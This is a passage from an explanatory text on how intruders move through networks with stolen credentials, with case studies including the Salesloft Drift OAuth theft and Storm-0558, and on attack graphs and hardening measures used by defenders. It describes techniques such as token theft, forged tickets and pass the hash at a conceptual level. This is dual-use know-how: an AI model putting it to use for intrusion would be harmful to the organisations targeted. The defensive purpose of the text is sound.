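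Recent versions of Kubernetes issue tokens that expire, and the cluster rejects a token once its container is gone. But an intruder who is still in the container can read the replacement token, as with machine roles. The API server can record which service account made each request. Many programs never call the API server, so a first request from one of their accounts deserves attention.

Clusters often run on cloud machines, which gives the intruder another way out. If a container can reach its node's metadata service, a program in the container may obtain the node's role and use it to reach services outside the cluster.

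### OAuth tokens and the Salesloft Drift theft

Companies also connect their online services to one another, often through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service access to their account at another without handing over a password. Suppose Marta's firm keeps its customer records in Salesforce, an online sales system, and buys a website chat tool that needs to add new contacts to those records. An administrator approves the connection on a Salesforce page, and Salesforce issues the chat tool's maker an access token and a refresh token. The maker sends the access token with each request. That token usually expires within hours, so the maker uses the refresh token to get new ones. The refresh token may last until somebody revokes it.

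The administrator may have had to enter a code from a phone to approve the connection, but Salesforce does not require another code each time the chat company presents its token. The chat company also holds tokens for its other customers. An intruder who reaches where it stores them can enter all those customers' Salesforce accounts without breaking into any of their networks.

This happened in 2025 to Salesloft, whose Drift product is an AI chat agent for company websites. Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, which the company hired to investigate. Between March and June, the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where programmers store code. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. The intruder then got into Drift's part of Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

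It is unclear how the intruder first got into the GitHub account. In September 2025 CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained this or how the intruder reached the Amazon environment. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) says that access keys for Amazon's cloud were stored with the code. But by its own account the article fills gaps in the public record with informed speculation, and SpecterOps sells software for mapping such chains of access. Mandiant's final summary makes SpecterOps' explanation more plausible, since it says that the intruder searched for secrets through GitHub and took some, but it does not say which of them opened the Amazon environment.

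*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. The intruder then searched the data for further credentials, such as passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud. On 9 August the intruder also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August.

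The intruder got into Salesforce with valid tokens from a service its customers had approved, not through a flaw in Salesforce itself. The customers had in effect made their records only as secure as Drift's cloud account, which was probably only as secure as Salesloft's code storage. SpecterOps relates this to the "clean source principle", which holds that anything a system depends on for its security must be as trustworthy as the system itself.

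Nobody has published a confirmed number of victims. Google told Cybersecurity Dive that it knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", and news reports have often repeated the number without "potentially". The public tracker *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise* lists 31 companies that disclosed being affected. One of them, Elastic, found that its Salesforce data was untouched and that only one email account was exposed. The true figure is probably well above 31, since many firms will not have announced that they were affected.

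Most of the listed companies said they had lost business contact details or the text of support requests. Support requests can be sensitive because customers sometimes paste a password or key into them when asking for help. Workday, which makes personnel software, advises customers not to do this, but it still had to search its records for any customers who had.

Revoking the Drift tokens did not disable those other credentials. In IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026), Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni said the credentials stay valid until each customer replaces them. In January 2026 the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a data breach and an extortion attempt, which news reports linked to data from the Drift theft.

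The stolen tokens did not set off login alarms, but their use could still be detected. According to Salesloft, genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of network addresses, so a successful connection from anywhere else was suspect. Some of the intruder's requests came through Tor, a network that hides the source of traffic.

Intruders can also trick a user into approving the connection. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths Tied to a Year of ShinyHunters* (2026) describes callers who posed as IT support and persuaded employees to approve an app disguised as one of Salesforce's own tools. The intruders controlled the app, so they could then use Salesforce with those employees' rights. Google was one of the victims in June 2025.

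A third method is to collect tokens from a vendor's running software. According to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026), an intruder used an old credential to enter the systems of Klue, a market research platform, on 11 June 2026. Klue had created the credential for a prototype it later abandoned. The intruder then changed Klue's code to collect the tokens customers used to connect Klue to Salesforce and other services. The security company Huntress, one of those customers, lost business contacts and price quotes.

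### Stolen signing keys

A service that receives a token must check that it is genuine. Asking the issuer about every request would be slow, so many issuers sign their tokens with a private key and publish a matching public key. Any service can check the signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can produce one.

An intruder with a stolen token has the rights of one account until the token expires or somebody revokes it. With a stolen signing key, the intruder can issue new tokens for any account the key covers and choose when they expire. Changing users' passwords does not help, since the intruder never uses them. The issuer has to withdraw the key, and every service has to stop accepting it.

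In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, used such a key to read email. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) counts 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals among the victims. The group read the mail of the US Commerce Secretary and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

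Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer email accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021, but delayed doing so. Staff replaced the consumer keys by hand until 2021, when Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether after the process caused a major outage. Staff received no automatic alert about the key's age.

The key should still have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys in one place, and had not properly updated the code that programs used to tell them apart. The business email service therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, which let the intruder open essentially any mailbox on the service worldwide.

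The tokens had valid signatures, but Microsoft's identity system had never issued them. Microsoft discovered this only after the State Department noticed unusual access to its mail and reported it. By the time of the review, Microsoft had considered 46 explanations for the theft of the key and still did not know how it happened.

Microsoft suspects a link to an earlier break-in, although the Cyber Safety Review Board notes that the company has no specific evidence for one. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks and gave an Affirmed engineer a login to its corporate network. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device. In 2021 the group captured an authentication token and used it to enter Microsoft's network as that engineer.

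Windows networks have a comparable key, which belongs to a built-in account and which the domain controller uses to protect every ticket-granting ticket. An intruder who steals it can forge tickets for any user on the network. Security staff call these forged tickets "golden tickets". The intruder normally needs control of a domain controller to get the key, and by then already has most of the network, so the key is mainly useful for getting back in after the firm has reset everyone's passwords.

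### Reusing a credential compared with exploiting a flaw

An intruder without a useful credential can try to exploit a flaw in a program that accepts connections on the next machine, as NotPetya did. The two methods have different requirements:

| | Reusing a credential | Exploiting a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What the intruder needs | A credential that the next machine accepts | A reachable program with an unfixed flaw, and an exploit that works on that version |
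| Rights gained | Those of the account | Those of the program, often SYSTEM or root |
| Effect of installing updates | Usually none | Stops the exploit if the update fixes that flaw |
| Typical record | A successful login | Often no login, but perhaps a crash, malformed traffic or a program started by a network service |
| What ends it | Changing or revoking the credential | Fixing the flaw or blocking access to the program |

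Getting a credential may be the hard part, since copying one from memory usually takes administrator rights on the current machine. Once the intruder has it, it tends to work reliably on every machine that accepts the account, whatever software version the machine runs. An exploit may fail or crash the target machine, and somebody may investigate the crash. Exploits are most useful when the current machine holds no credentials that work elsewhere.

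Intruders also combine the two methods. Storm-0558 had a stolen key that should have opened only consumer mailboxes, and it needed a flaw in Microsoft's validation to reach business mailboxes.

Reusing stolen credentials can attract attention. NotPetya tried its stolen accounts on every machine it could find, and Gofman showed that the resulting burst of Kerberos requests looked nothing like the user's normal behaviour. A patient intruder can keep much closer to an account's usual activity. At the engineering firm, the backup account logs in to the payroll database from the file server every night. If the intruder uses the account from the same server at the same hour, the login record will look like any other night's.

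## Working out what a given foothold can reach

The route from Marta's computer to the payroll database existed before the intruder arrived. The firm could have found it by recording which machines hold which credentials and what each credential opens. An attack graph is a map made from such records. Its nodes are machines, accounts and rights. A directed edge, or arrow, runs from one node to another if whoever controls the first can gain control of the second.

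On such a map, the intruder's route looks like this:

Marta's account → administrator of her computer → technician's account → ordinary user of the file server → administrator of the file server → backup account → payroll database

The file server appears twice because its administrator can copy the backup account's credential and its ordinary users cannot.

Researchers use the term "attack graph" loosely. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) cites a survey of more than 180 attack graphs and attack trees that found over 90 definitions. Some graphs include software flaws and firewall rules, while others include only accounts and permissions. A claim that an intruder "cannot reach" something therefore means little unless the reader knows which kinds of edge the graph contains.

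### Why a list of weaknesses misses chains

A security audit usually produces a list of findings, each with a severity score. An audit of Marta's firm might have rated the label printer's service a medium risk and the technician's nightly task a low one. It would not have listed the backup account's access to the payroll, because the account needs that access. The firm could therefore have fixed every critical finding and still left the whole route open.

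In *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, a doctoral thesis on defending Windows networks, Ngo (2026) objects to ranking weaknesses by score because the scores describe each weakness separately and don't show how several can combine. Ngo quotes a well-known remark by John Lambert of Microsoft: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs."

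Chains are especially easy to miss when they cross from one team's system to another's. Kohler (2026), in *BloodHound Enterprise Expands Beyond Microsoft*, describes a company that managed staff logins through Okta and kept its code on GitHub. Any employee whose account came through Okta could take over critical code on GitHub and highly privileged roles in Amazon's cloud. Kohler notes that the administrators of two services can each configure their own part correctly and still leave a path for an intruder. Kohler is the chief product officer of SpecterOps and so has an interest in the subject, but the problem doesn't depend on SpecterOps's product.

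### Reachability and minimum cuts

A node is reachable from a foothold if a chain of edges leads from the foothold to it. To find every reachable node, a program starts with the foothold, adds the nodes its edges lead to, then the nodes their edges lead to, and continues until it finds no new ones. The program never has to follow the same edge twice, so the calculation is quick even on a graph with millions of edges.

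The defender then has to decide which edges to remove. A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no path from any foothold to the target. Each edge has a weight that reflects the burden of removing it, and a minimum cut is the cut with the lowest total weight. If all edges have the same weight, this is the cut with the fewest edges. Edges the firm cannot do without get infinite weight, which keeps them out of the minimum cut. For example, Marta's firm has to let a backup account read the payroll database, but it can remove the edge from the file server to that account.

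When all edges have equal weight, the number of edges in the minimum cut also equals the largest number of paths an intruder could take that have no edge in common, a result known as Menger's theorem. If the minimum cut is a single edge, every path runs through that edge, which security staff call a choke point.

### An example with 100 workstations

Suppose a firm has 100 workstations on a Windows network, and an intruder may start from any of them as its local administrator, able to copy the credentials it holds. One workstation holds the credential of a domain administrator, an account that controls every machine and account on the network. Ten others hold a helpdesk credential that gives administrator rights on all 100 workstations.

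The number of footholds that lead to control of the domain depends on the firm's settings:

1. **All workstations share one local administrator password.** The intruder can go from any workstation to any other, including the one with the domain administrator's credential. All 100 footholds lead to domain control.
2. **Each workstation gets its own password.** An intruder on one of the 89 workstations without a useful credential is now stuck there. The ten with the helpdesk credential still lead to the domain administrator's workstation, which is itself a possible foothold, so the count is 11.
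3. **The firm splits the helpdesk account.** It divides the workstations into five groups of 20 and gives each group its own helpdesk account. Two workstations in each group hold that group's credential. Only the two in the domain administrator's group lead to the domain administrator's workstation, which makes 3.
4. **Domain administrators stop signing in to workstations.** They use separate machines, and no workstation holds their credential any more. By these edges, none of the 100 footholds leads to domain control.

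Domain control is not the only thing worth counting. The table adds the number of workstations that an intruder could control from an average foothold, including the foothold itself:

| Settings, each added to the last | Footholds leading to domain control | Workstations controlled, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Shared local password | 100 | 100 |
| Unique local passwords | 11 | 11.9 |
| Split helpdesk accounts | 3 | 5.5 |
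| No domain administrator logins on workstations | 0 | 2.9 |

The minimum cut was a single edge, from the domain administrator's workstation to the credential it held. The firm could have started there and gone from 100 to 0 by changing where one person signs in. But a minimum cut protects only the target the defender has chosen. If the firm had stopped there and kept the shared password, an intruder on any one workstation could still have taken over all 100 and encrypted every file the staff had saved on them.

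The cut also grows with the number of exposed credentials. If three workstations had held a domain administrator's credential, the firm would have had to remove it from all three, since an intruder might start on any of them.

### Why no algorithm can answer the question for every system

The edges in this example stay the same while the intruder moves along them. In a real system, an intruder may also be able to change who has access to what, as O'Hara might with file X in Saltzer and Schroeder's example. The question is then whether any sequence of permitted changes could ever give the intruder access.

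Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, called this the safety question and proved that no algorithm can answer it for every system. They modelled a system as a table with a row for each subject (their word for a principal), a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. The system's rules are commands that check whether certain rights are present and, if so, change the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it.

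The proof shows that such a table can work as a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, and can run any program. Harrison and colleagues represented each cell of the tape by a subject that owns the subject for the next cell. They recorded the symbol in a cell as a right that the subject holds over itself, and used one more right to mark the machine's position and state. Each step of the machine then becomes a command that replaces a few rights. When the machine moves past the last subject, a command creates another.

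They arranged the commands so that a particular right appears in the table only if the program reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always determine whether that right would ever appear could also determine whether any program will finish, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that this is impossible.

The result assumes that the system's designer may choose any commands of this form and that subjects can create new subjects without limit. It also assumes that any subject can run any command whenever the command's conditions hold. A file's owner can always give access away, so Harrison and colleagues advise removing trusted people from the table before asking whether a right could leak.

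The question is answerable in principle because a real computer can hold only a limited number of subjects, but answering it may take far too long. Harrison and colleagues showed that even if nobody can create anything new, the general problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table.

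They did find an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation, but they considered such systems too limited to be realistic. In their model of Unix, even creating a file takes two operations, one to create it and one to record its owner. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and corrected a mistake in the proof of how hard this special case is.

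It is still possible to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compared the problem with checking whether a programming language's grammar is ambiguous. No algorithm can decide this for every grammar, but designers routinely prove that the grammars they use are unambiguous. The practical lesson is to restrict a system's rules until checking its safety becomes manageable.

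### The take-grant model

The take-grant model represents a system as a graph. Its nodes are subjects, which can act, and objects, which cannot, and each edge carries the rights one node holds over another. The model allows only four ways of changing rights, which Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* sets out.

- **Take:** a subject with the take right over a node can copy any right that the node holds.
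- **Grant:** a subject with the grant right over a node can give it any right that the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up rights that it holds over another node.

An intruder who copies credentials from a computer is doing something very similar to taking. The rules also have a less obvious consequence, which is that rights can flow backwards if both sides cooperate. Suppose Ana has the take right over Ben and may read a file that Ben may not. No single rule lets Ben obtain her right, but together they can pass it to him:

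1. Ben creates a new object and has the take and grant rights over it.
2. Ana takes Ben's grant right over the object.
3. Ana grants the object her right to read the file.
4. Ben takes that right from the object.

Among cooperating subjects, therefore, the direction of a take or grant edge doesn't matter. Any group of subjects joined by such edges forms what Bishop calls an island, and any member can acquire a right that another holds. Rights can pass between islands only along certain patterns of edges, and a program can check for these patterns in time proportional to the size of the graph. This remains true even though subjects can create any number of new nodes.

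The speed comes from assuming that the system has no other ways of passing on rights and that everybody is willing to help. Bishop also describes an equally fast test for theft, in which nobody who held the right at the start gives it away. The thief needs a way to gain the take right over somebody or something that holds the right being stolen.

Information can also spread without any transfer of rights. A payroll clerk might copy salary figures from a database into a shared folder, and everyone who can open the folder could then read them without gaining any right to the database. Bishop adds separate rules to trace such flows, which an attack graph that follows only rights will miss.

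Practical attack graphs have more kinds of edge than the take-grant model, but they avoid the undecidability result in a similar way. Their designers choose the kinds of step in advance and can treat the right to change an access list as another edge. They also usually assume that an intruder keeps everything gained so far. The program then only has to follow edges to find what the intruder can reach.

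### The Heat-ray study

Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) applied this approach in *Heat-ray* to a real organisation with almost 200,000 machines. They studied what they called identity snowball attacks, in which an intruder repeatedly moves to new machines using the accounts signed in to each captured one. They knew of no such attack on a large company's internal network, but eight years later NotPetya spread through companies in much this way.

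The data covered eight and a half days in March 2007. The graph contained 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups, which are lists of accounts that receive rights together. It had about 4.5 million edges of four kinds. Each edge meant that an account had signed in to a machine, an account belonged to a group, an account had administrator rights on a machine, or a group had administrator rights on a machine.

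The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those that somebody had signed in to, and calculated how many other machines an intruder could take over from each. The total was more than 1,000 for 981 of them. This calculation assumed that every login would happen again. The researchers also tried the opposite assumption, that no login would recur and an intruder could use each one only at the moment it happened. Under that assumption, an intruder starting from the median machine in a sample of 100 could still take over more than 700 machines within a day.

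Because the researchers wanted to protect ordinary desktops as well as important servers, they had no single target for a minimum cut. They used a sparsest cut instead, which looks for edges that are cheap to remove and separate many pairs of machines. The quantity to minimise is:

cost of the removed edges ÷ number of pairs of machines they separate

Finding the exact answer is too slow on a large graph, so Heat-ray estimated it from a sample of shortest paths. An edge on many of those paths was a good candidate for removal. In each round, the program proposed 900 changes, a person accepted or rejected them, and the program used those decisions to estimate which other changes would be acceptable.

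The first round led to 78 changes and reduced the number of dangerous starting machines from 981 to 453. Most of this drop came from removing administrator rights from a few groups with thousands of members. Other changes included rewriting scripts that used a powerful account to sign in to many machines. Later rounds mostly restricted where powerful accounts could sign in. After ten rounds, the number of dangerous starting machines had fallen by 96%, to 41.

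The researchers also tested simpler rules that look at each group or account by itself:

| Method | Dangerous starting machines, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Limit each powerful account to one machine | over 776 |
| Remove administrator rights from groups with many members and many machines | over 503 |
| Both rules together | over 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

Each rule alone left most of the machines dangerous, because an intruder who could not use one kind of edge could often use another. The comparison is not perfectly even, since the two rules together made 6,000 proposals and Heat-ray made 9,000, but the gap is large. Learning from the person's answers mattered less than choosing edges by their effect on the whole graph. Without the learning, the number of dangerous machines averaged 2.6% higher in the first two rounds, 21.4% higher in the next six and 7%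 higher in the last two.

The 96% figure comes from a calculation on a graph, and nobody attacked the network before and after the changes to confirm it. Choosing the changes over ten rounds took less than three hours, which doesn't include the time needed to make them. The researchers judged proposals by guidelines worked out with the organisation's administrators and based on assumptions such as most of the powerful accounts needing only one secure machine. They also studied only one organisation. Still, the study gives good evidence that almost any machine in a large network can be a dangerous foothold, and that a fairly small number of changes can remove most of the paths.

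### Current attack-path tools

The best-known tool of this kind is BloodHound, released in 2016. It was built for Active Directory, the Microsoft software that manages accounts and permissions on most large companies' Windows networks, and it models the same snowball attack as Heat-ray. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) notes that both administrators and intruders use it. The data behind an attack graph shows how to take over the network, so a firm that collects it must protect it.

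BloodHound later added Microsoft's cloud accounts. McKernan (2025), in *BloodHound Community Edition v8 Launches with OpenGraph*, announced a way to include other cloud services, online software and devices. In March 2026 SpecterOps added ready-made support to its commercial version for Okta, GitHub and Jamf, a tool companies use to manage Apple computers. This wider coverage matters for thefts like the one at Salesloft, where the path ran through several companies' services and a map of any one Windows network would have shown almost none of it.

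These paths are still common despite the tools. Ngo cites a 2025 report that about 70% of users in the networks surveyed had at least one path to "Tier 0", the accounts and machines that control the whole directory. Administrators make mistakes and sign in where they shouldn't, so a network that had no such paths last year may have some now.

A complete map may show more paths than a firm has the staff to close. A computer can find a minimum cut quickly, but the cut may contain more edges than the firm can remove. Choosing the best edges when only a limited number can be removed is a harder problem, and *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms* gives methods that solve it faster by exploiting the typical structure of Active Directory networks. Some edges are also indispensable. Ngo proposes a program that shows an administrator one path at a time, asks which edge can be removed, and uses the answer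 to choose the next path, much as Heat-ray learned from rejected proposals.

### Stale data, unknown flaws and unlikely edges

Logins change from hour to hour, so a graph made on Monday may be wrong by Tuesday. In the 100-workstation example, the last setting left no path to domain control. If a domain administrator then signs in to one workstation for an urgent fix, two or three footholds again lead to domain control, depending on whether that workstation also holds a helpdesk credential. A weekly scan may never record the login.

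Heat-ray kept every login from the observation period in the graph, which reduces the chance of missing one that recurs. It still misses a quarterly login that fell outside the period. Old data can also produce paths that no longer exist, and administrators who keep investigating them may stop trusting the tool.

An intruder can also falsify the data on a captured machine, so Dunagan and colleagues took their login records from the domain controller instead.

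Unknown software flaws are harder to deal with because nobody can draw edges for them in an attack graph. Bishop calls a model "safe" if no permitted change leads to a forbidden state, and a system "secure" if it also implements such a model correctly. An attack graph can at best show that the model is safe. Heat-ray left out all software flaws, including those that let an ordinary user become administrator.

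Defenders can still test how much a flaw would matter by adding it to the graph as a hypothetical edge. Suppose a flaw in Windows file sharing let any workstation take over any other. Unique passwords and split helpdesk accounts would no longer stop an intruder from moving between the 100 workstations. If one of them held a domain administrator's credential, all 100 footholds would lead to domain control again. If none did, the count would stay at zero, provided the domain controller and the administrators' own machines did not have the same flaw. Keeping powerful credentials off ordinary machines therefore protects the domain against some flaws that are still unknown.

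Other edges are real but unlikely to work. An exploit may succeed only on some machines, or a step may depend on an administrator signing in while the intruder is waiting. Reachability treats all of these as certain. Suppose a path has four independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The intruder then has about a 6% chance of completing it. With ten separate such paths, the chance that at least one works is about 48%. If all ten share the same first step, that chance falls to about 37%.

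Such figures depend on guesses, and an intruder who fails may be able to try again. Running the calculation twice is often more useful, once with only the edges an intruder could use at will and once with the doubtful ones included. Any path that appears in the first calculation needs closing, however likely the other paths are to work. If a path appears only in the second, the firm can look for an edge that is easy to remove or run a live test of the doubtful step.

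## Limiting what a foothold can reach

A large network usually has more attack paths than a firm can close at once, so it makes sense to start with the accounts that control everything else. An intruder who takes one of them can reset passwords, rewrite firewall rules and undo the other defences.

| Step | Edge it removes | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Protect the accounts that control everything | From an ordinary machine to a powerful account signed in there | An intruder with such an account can undo the other steps |
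| 2. Make local passwords unique | From one machine to every other machine with the same local administrator password | It is cheap and removes many edges at once |
| 3. Remove standing privilege | From an account to machines it does not currently need to administer | The firm has to find out what each job requires |
| 4. Shorten credential lifetimes | From an old copy of a credential to the account it opens | The firm has to find every program that uses the credential |
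| 5. Segment the network | From one machine to another that it has no reason to contact | The firm has to know its normal traffic and keep the rules up to date |

A firm can change this order if its own attack graph justifies it. For example, if groups with thousands of members hold administrator rights, as in the Heat-ray study, the firm should address this immediately.

### Administrative tiers

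Microsoft recommends dividing a Windows network into three tiers. Tier 0 contains the domain controllers, the domain administrators and everything that can control them. Tier 1 contains business servers, such as file servers and databases, and the accounts that administer them. Tier 2 contains staff computers and ordinary accounts. Windows then blocks an account from signing in to a machine in another tier.

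This rule mainly restricts powerful accounts. For example, a domain administrator is not allowed to sign in to Marta's computer to repair it, so someone with a Tier 2 account has to do it. Ordinary users can still read from the higher tiers, because they need the domain controllers to log in and the servers to do their work.

At the engineering firm, tiers would have stopped the intruder from using the technician's account on the file server. But the file server and the payroll database are both in Tier 1, so the intruder could still have taken the last step, using the backup account to move from one to the other.

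The burden falls mostly on administrators. Anyone who works in two tiers needs two accounts and two computers, and must not read email on the Tier 0 computer.

A common mistake is to leave a system or account out of Tier 0. Microsoft includes any account with privileged access to a Tier 0 machine, even if it is not a domain administrator, and any server that manages software on those machines. A firm may guard its domain controllers but forget the backup system that holds copies of their disks, or the hypervisor they run on. An attack graph will show the omission as a path into Tier 0 from a lower tier, if the graph includes those systems.

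Administrators also take shortcuts when something urgent breaks, such as using a Tier 0 account to sign in to a lower-tier machine. The log will show a refused login if the block on these sign-ins works, or a successful one if somebody has made an exception. Microsoft advises resetting the password of any account exposed this way, though tickets already issued to the account may keep working for hours.

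### Unique local passwords

Microsoft's LAPS tool gives each computer's local administrator account its own random password and stores it in the computer's record in Active Directory. The firm decides who may look up each password, such as helpdesk staff. In the example with 100 workstations, this one change reduced the number of footholds leading to domain control from 100 to 11. It requires little beyond the time staff spend looking up passwords.

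LAPS covers only one account per computer, according to Microsoft. If an installer or a technician created a second administrator account with the same password on every computer, an intruder can still use that account. Microsoft therefore suggests also blocking local administrator accounts from logging in over the network. Any such login that succeeds is a sign that the block has a gap.

The tool can also stop working on some computers without anyone noticing. One of Microsoft's monitoring products flags computers whose stored password has not changed for 60 days.

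If every helpdesk account can read all the stored passwords, an intruder who steals one helpdesk account can become administrator of every workstation. The firm can let each team read the passwords for only its own machines, and set an alert for any account that looks up many passwords in a short time.

### Temporary elevation with approval

Suppose a technician needs administrator rights on servers for five hours a week. If the rights are permanent, an intruder who steals the account has them for all 168 hours. With temporary elevation, the account has ordinary rights until the technician needs more:

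1. The technician requests administrator rights on one server, giving a reason and an end time.
2. A colleague checks the request against an independent record, such as a repair ticket, and approves it.
3. The system grants the rights, records who approved them and withdraws them at the end time.

This removes the edge from the account to the servers for about 97% of the week. An intruder who controls the technician's computer can still wait for an approved session or send a request in the technician's name. The colleague should therefore phone the technician before approving an unexpected request.

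Approval slows repairs, and someone has to be available at night to give it. The firm also needs an emergency account in case the approval system fails. The firm should lock away that account's credential and set off an alarm whenever anyone uses it. Because the approval system can grant powerful rights, it belongs in the same tier as the most powerful account it can grant access to.

Colleagues often approve requests out of habit. If they approve them within seconds, or always for the longest time allowed, they are probably not reading them. Another common mistake is to introduce temporary rights but leave the old permanent ones in place. Listing the members of each administrator group will show any permanent rights that remain.

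In Windows, a Kerberos ticket lists the groups its owner belonged to when the domain controller issued it. If a user is given administrator rights for an hour, a ticket issued during that hour can therefore still carry those rights afterward, unless the system makes it expire when the hour ends.

Programs, including AI agents, are harder to fit into this scheme. A backup that runs at three in the morning cannot wait for a colleague to approve its access, so its account needs narrow permanent rights instead.

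### Credential rotation

Rotation means replacing a credential and cancelling the old one, so any stolen copy stops working. If a theft is equally likely at any moment, the stolen credential will on average have half its lifetime left. That is about 45 days for a password changed every 90 days, and 30 minutes for a token that lasts an hour. A credential with no expiry date works until somebody cancels it.

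Rotating credentials does little while an intruder can still read each new one, as on a compromised cloud machine. It is most useful for invalidating forgotten copies in scripts, backups and old messages.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted about 28.65 million new secrets (passwords, keys and tokens) in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. However, commits (recorded changes to code) rose by 43%, so secrets per commit fell slightly. Keys for AI services made up almost 1.3 million of the total and rose by 81%. GitGuardian sells software that finds exposed secrets, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious.

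How long secrets stay valid is more worrying. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. The share had been nearly 70% a year earlier, so in twelve months the owners had cancelled fewer than one in ten of the secrets that still worked.

These percentages do not measure how much damage an intruder could do with each secret. GitGuardian notes that many working secrets give access to little of importance, and that 46% of the critical ones belong to types it cannot test automatically.

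Secrets in private code matter more for lateral movement, since an intruder with a foothold can often read that code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. About 28% of leaks were entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste passwords when rushing to fix something. In data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through software packages in November 2025, GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 compromised machines. Of those machines, 59% were automated build servers rather than personal computers.

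An intruder needs no special skill to use a credential left in public. An opinion column in SC Media (2026) describes a May 2026 security test in which Google's Gemini model got into three real companies. It got into two of them with a working credential from a public code repository, and into the third by guessing a password.

According to GitGuardian, security teams leave old secrets in place because replacing one might stop a program that the business depends on. That fear is reasonable. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer signing keys because of an outage, and Storm-0558 later used one of those keys.

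The firm can reduce the risk by issuing the new credential while the old one still works. It then moves each program over, checks the logs until nothing uses the old credential, and cancels it. People often forget to cancel it because everything already works. The firm can find these leftover credentials by testing whether retired ones still work and by listing those older than its rules allow.

### The retirement of NTLM

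Microsoft is phasing out NTLM, the protocol that makes pass the hash possible. In November 2026, Windows still allowed NTLM logins over the network, according to Windows Forum's *Windows NTLM Hardening in 2026* (2026).

Microsoft has already removed NTLMv1, an early version of NTLM, from Windows 11 24H2 and Windows Server 2025. Some automatic logins to Wi-Fi, wired networks and remote-access services still depended on credentials derived from it. According to the latest revision of Microsoft's *Manage NTLMv1 changes and prevent network authentication issues in Windows* (2025), updates since 13 October 2026 block those credentials by default.

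The block does not apply if an administrator has chosen another setting. It also has no effect on computers that use Credential Guard, a Windows feature that already protects these secrets. Users can still type their passwords, and administrators can lift the block temporarily while they replace whatever the block breaks.

The November update added NTLM signing on the client side. Signing lets the receiving computer detect messages altered in transit. It does not prevent pass the hash, because an intruder with the hash can produce valid signatures too.

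Microsoft will block network NTLM by default in the next major release of Windows Server and the matching versions of Windows, according to *Advancing Windows security* (mariam_gewida, 2026), a post on its blog for IT staff. Administrators will be able to turn NTLM back on. Microsoft later said in a Q&A that existing versions will continue to support NTLM, so a firm that waits for the new release may keep the problem for years.

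Many networks still need NTLM because Kerberos normally requires a reachable domain controller and a registered name for the service. A program that connects to an IP address, for example, falls back to NTLM. Two new Windows features cover some of these cases. With IAKerb, the server passes Kerberos messages to a domain controller that the user's computer cannot reach. LocalKDC issues tickets for accounts that exist on only one machine. Petri's *Microsoft Previews IAKerb And LocalKDC To Reduce NTLM Reliance in Windows 11* gives the second half of 2026 as the planned release date. Neither feature helps with an old device that supports only NTLM.

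Firms can start by finding out where they use NTLM. Newer Windows logs record the account, the program and the reason Kerberos failed. Ebi Study's *NTLM廃止はいつ？* (2026) reports that the October updates extended this logging to Windows Server 2019 and 2022. Microsoft advises then blocking NTLM in stages, starting with privileged accounts and less important services.

Microsoft reports that several companies have cut their NTLM use by more than 90% and a few have blocked it completely, but it does not name them or explain how they measured the reduction. Even after a large cut, an intruder who steals a domain administrator's hash can do as much damage as before if the network still accepts NTLM from that account.

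### Segmentation and its exceptions

Segmentation limits which machines can connect to each other. It works against both stolen credentials and exploits, because an intruder usually needs a connection to the next machine to use either. NotPetya, for example, had to connect to each new computer whichever method it used. Segmentation can also block an exploit for a flaw that nobody has reported yet.

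Staff computers are the easiest place to start. The firm sets the firewall on each one to block incoming connections except those on a list. Microsoft suggests trying this on a test group and reading the firewall logs to find legitimate tools that need an exception, such as remote support software. The firm also has to stop each computer from adding local rules, which could allow connections that the central rules block.

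Dividing up the servers takes more work. In micro-segmentation, which NIST describes as one route to zero trust, the firm puts a gateway in front of each resource or small group of resources, or runs firewall software on the machines themselves. Someone has to find out which connections each business process needs and update the rules whenever the process changes. NIST considers basic firewalls a very poor choice for this because they are expensive to administer and slow to adapt.

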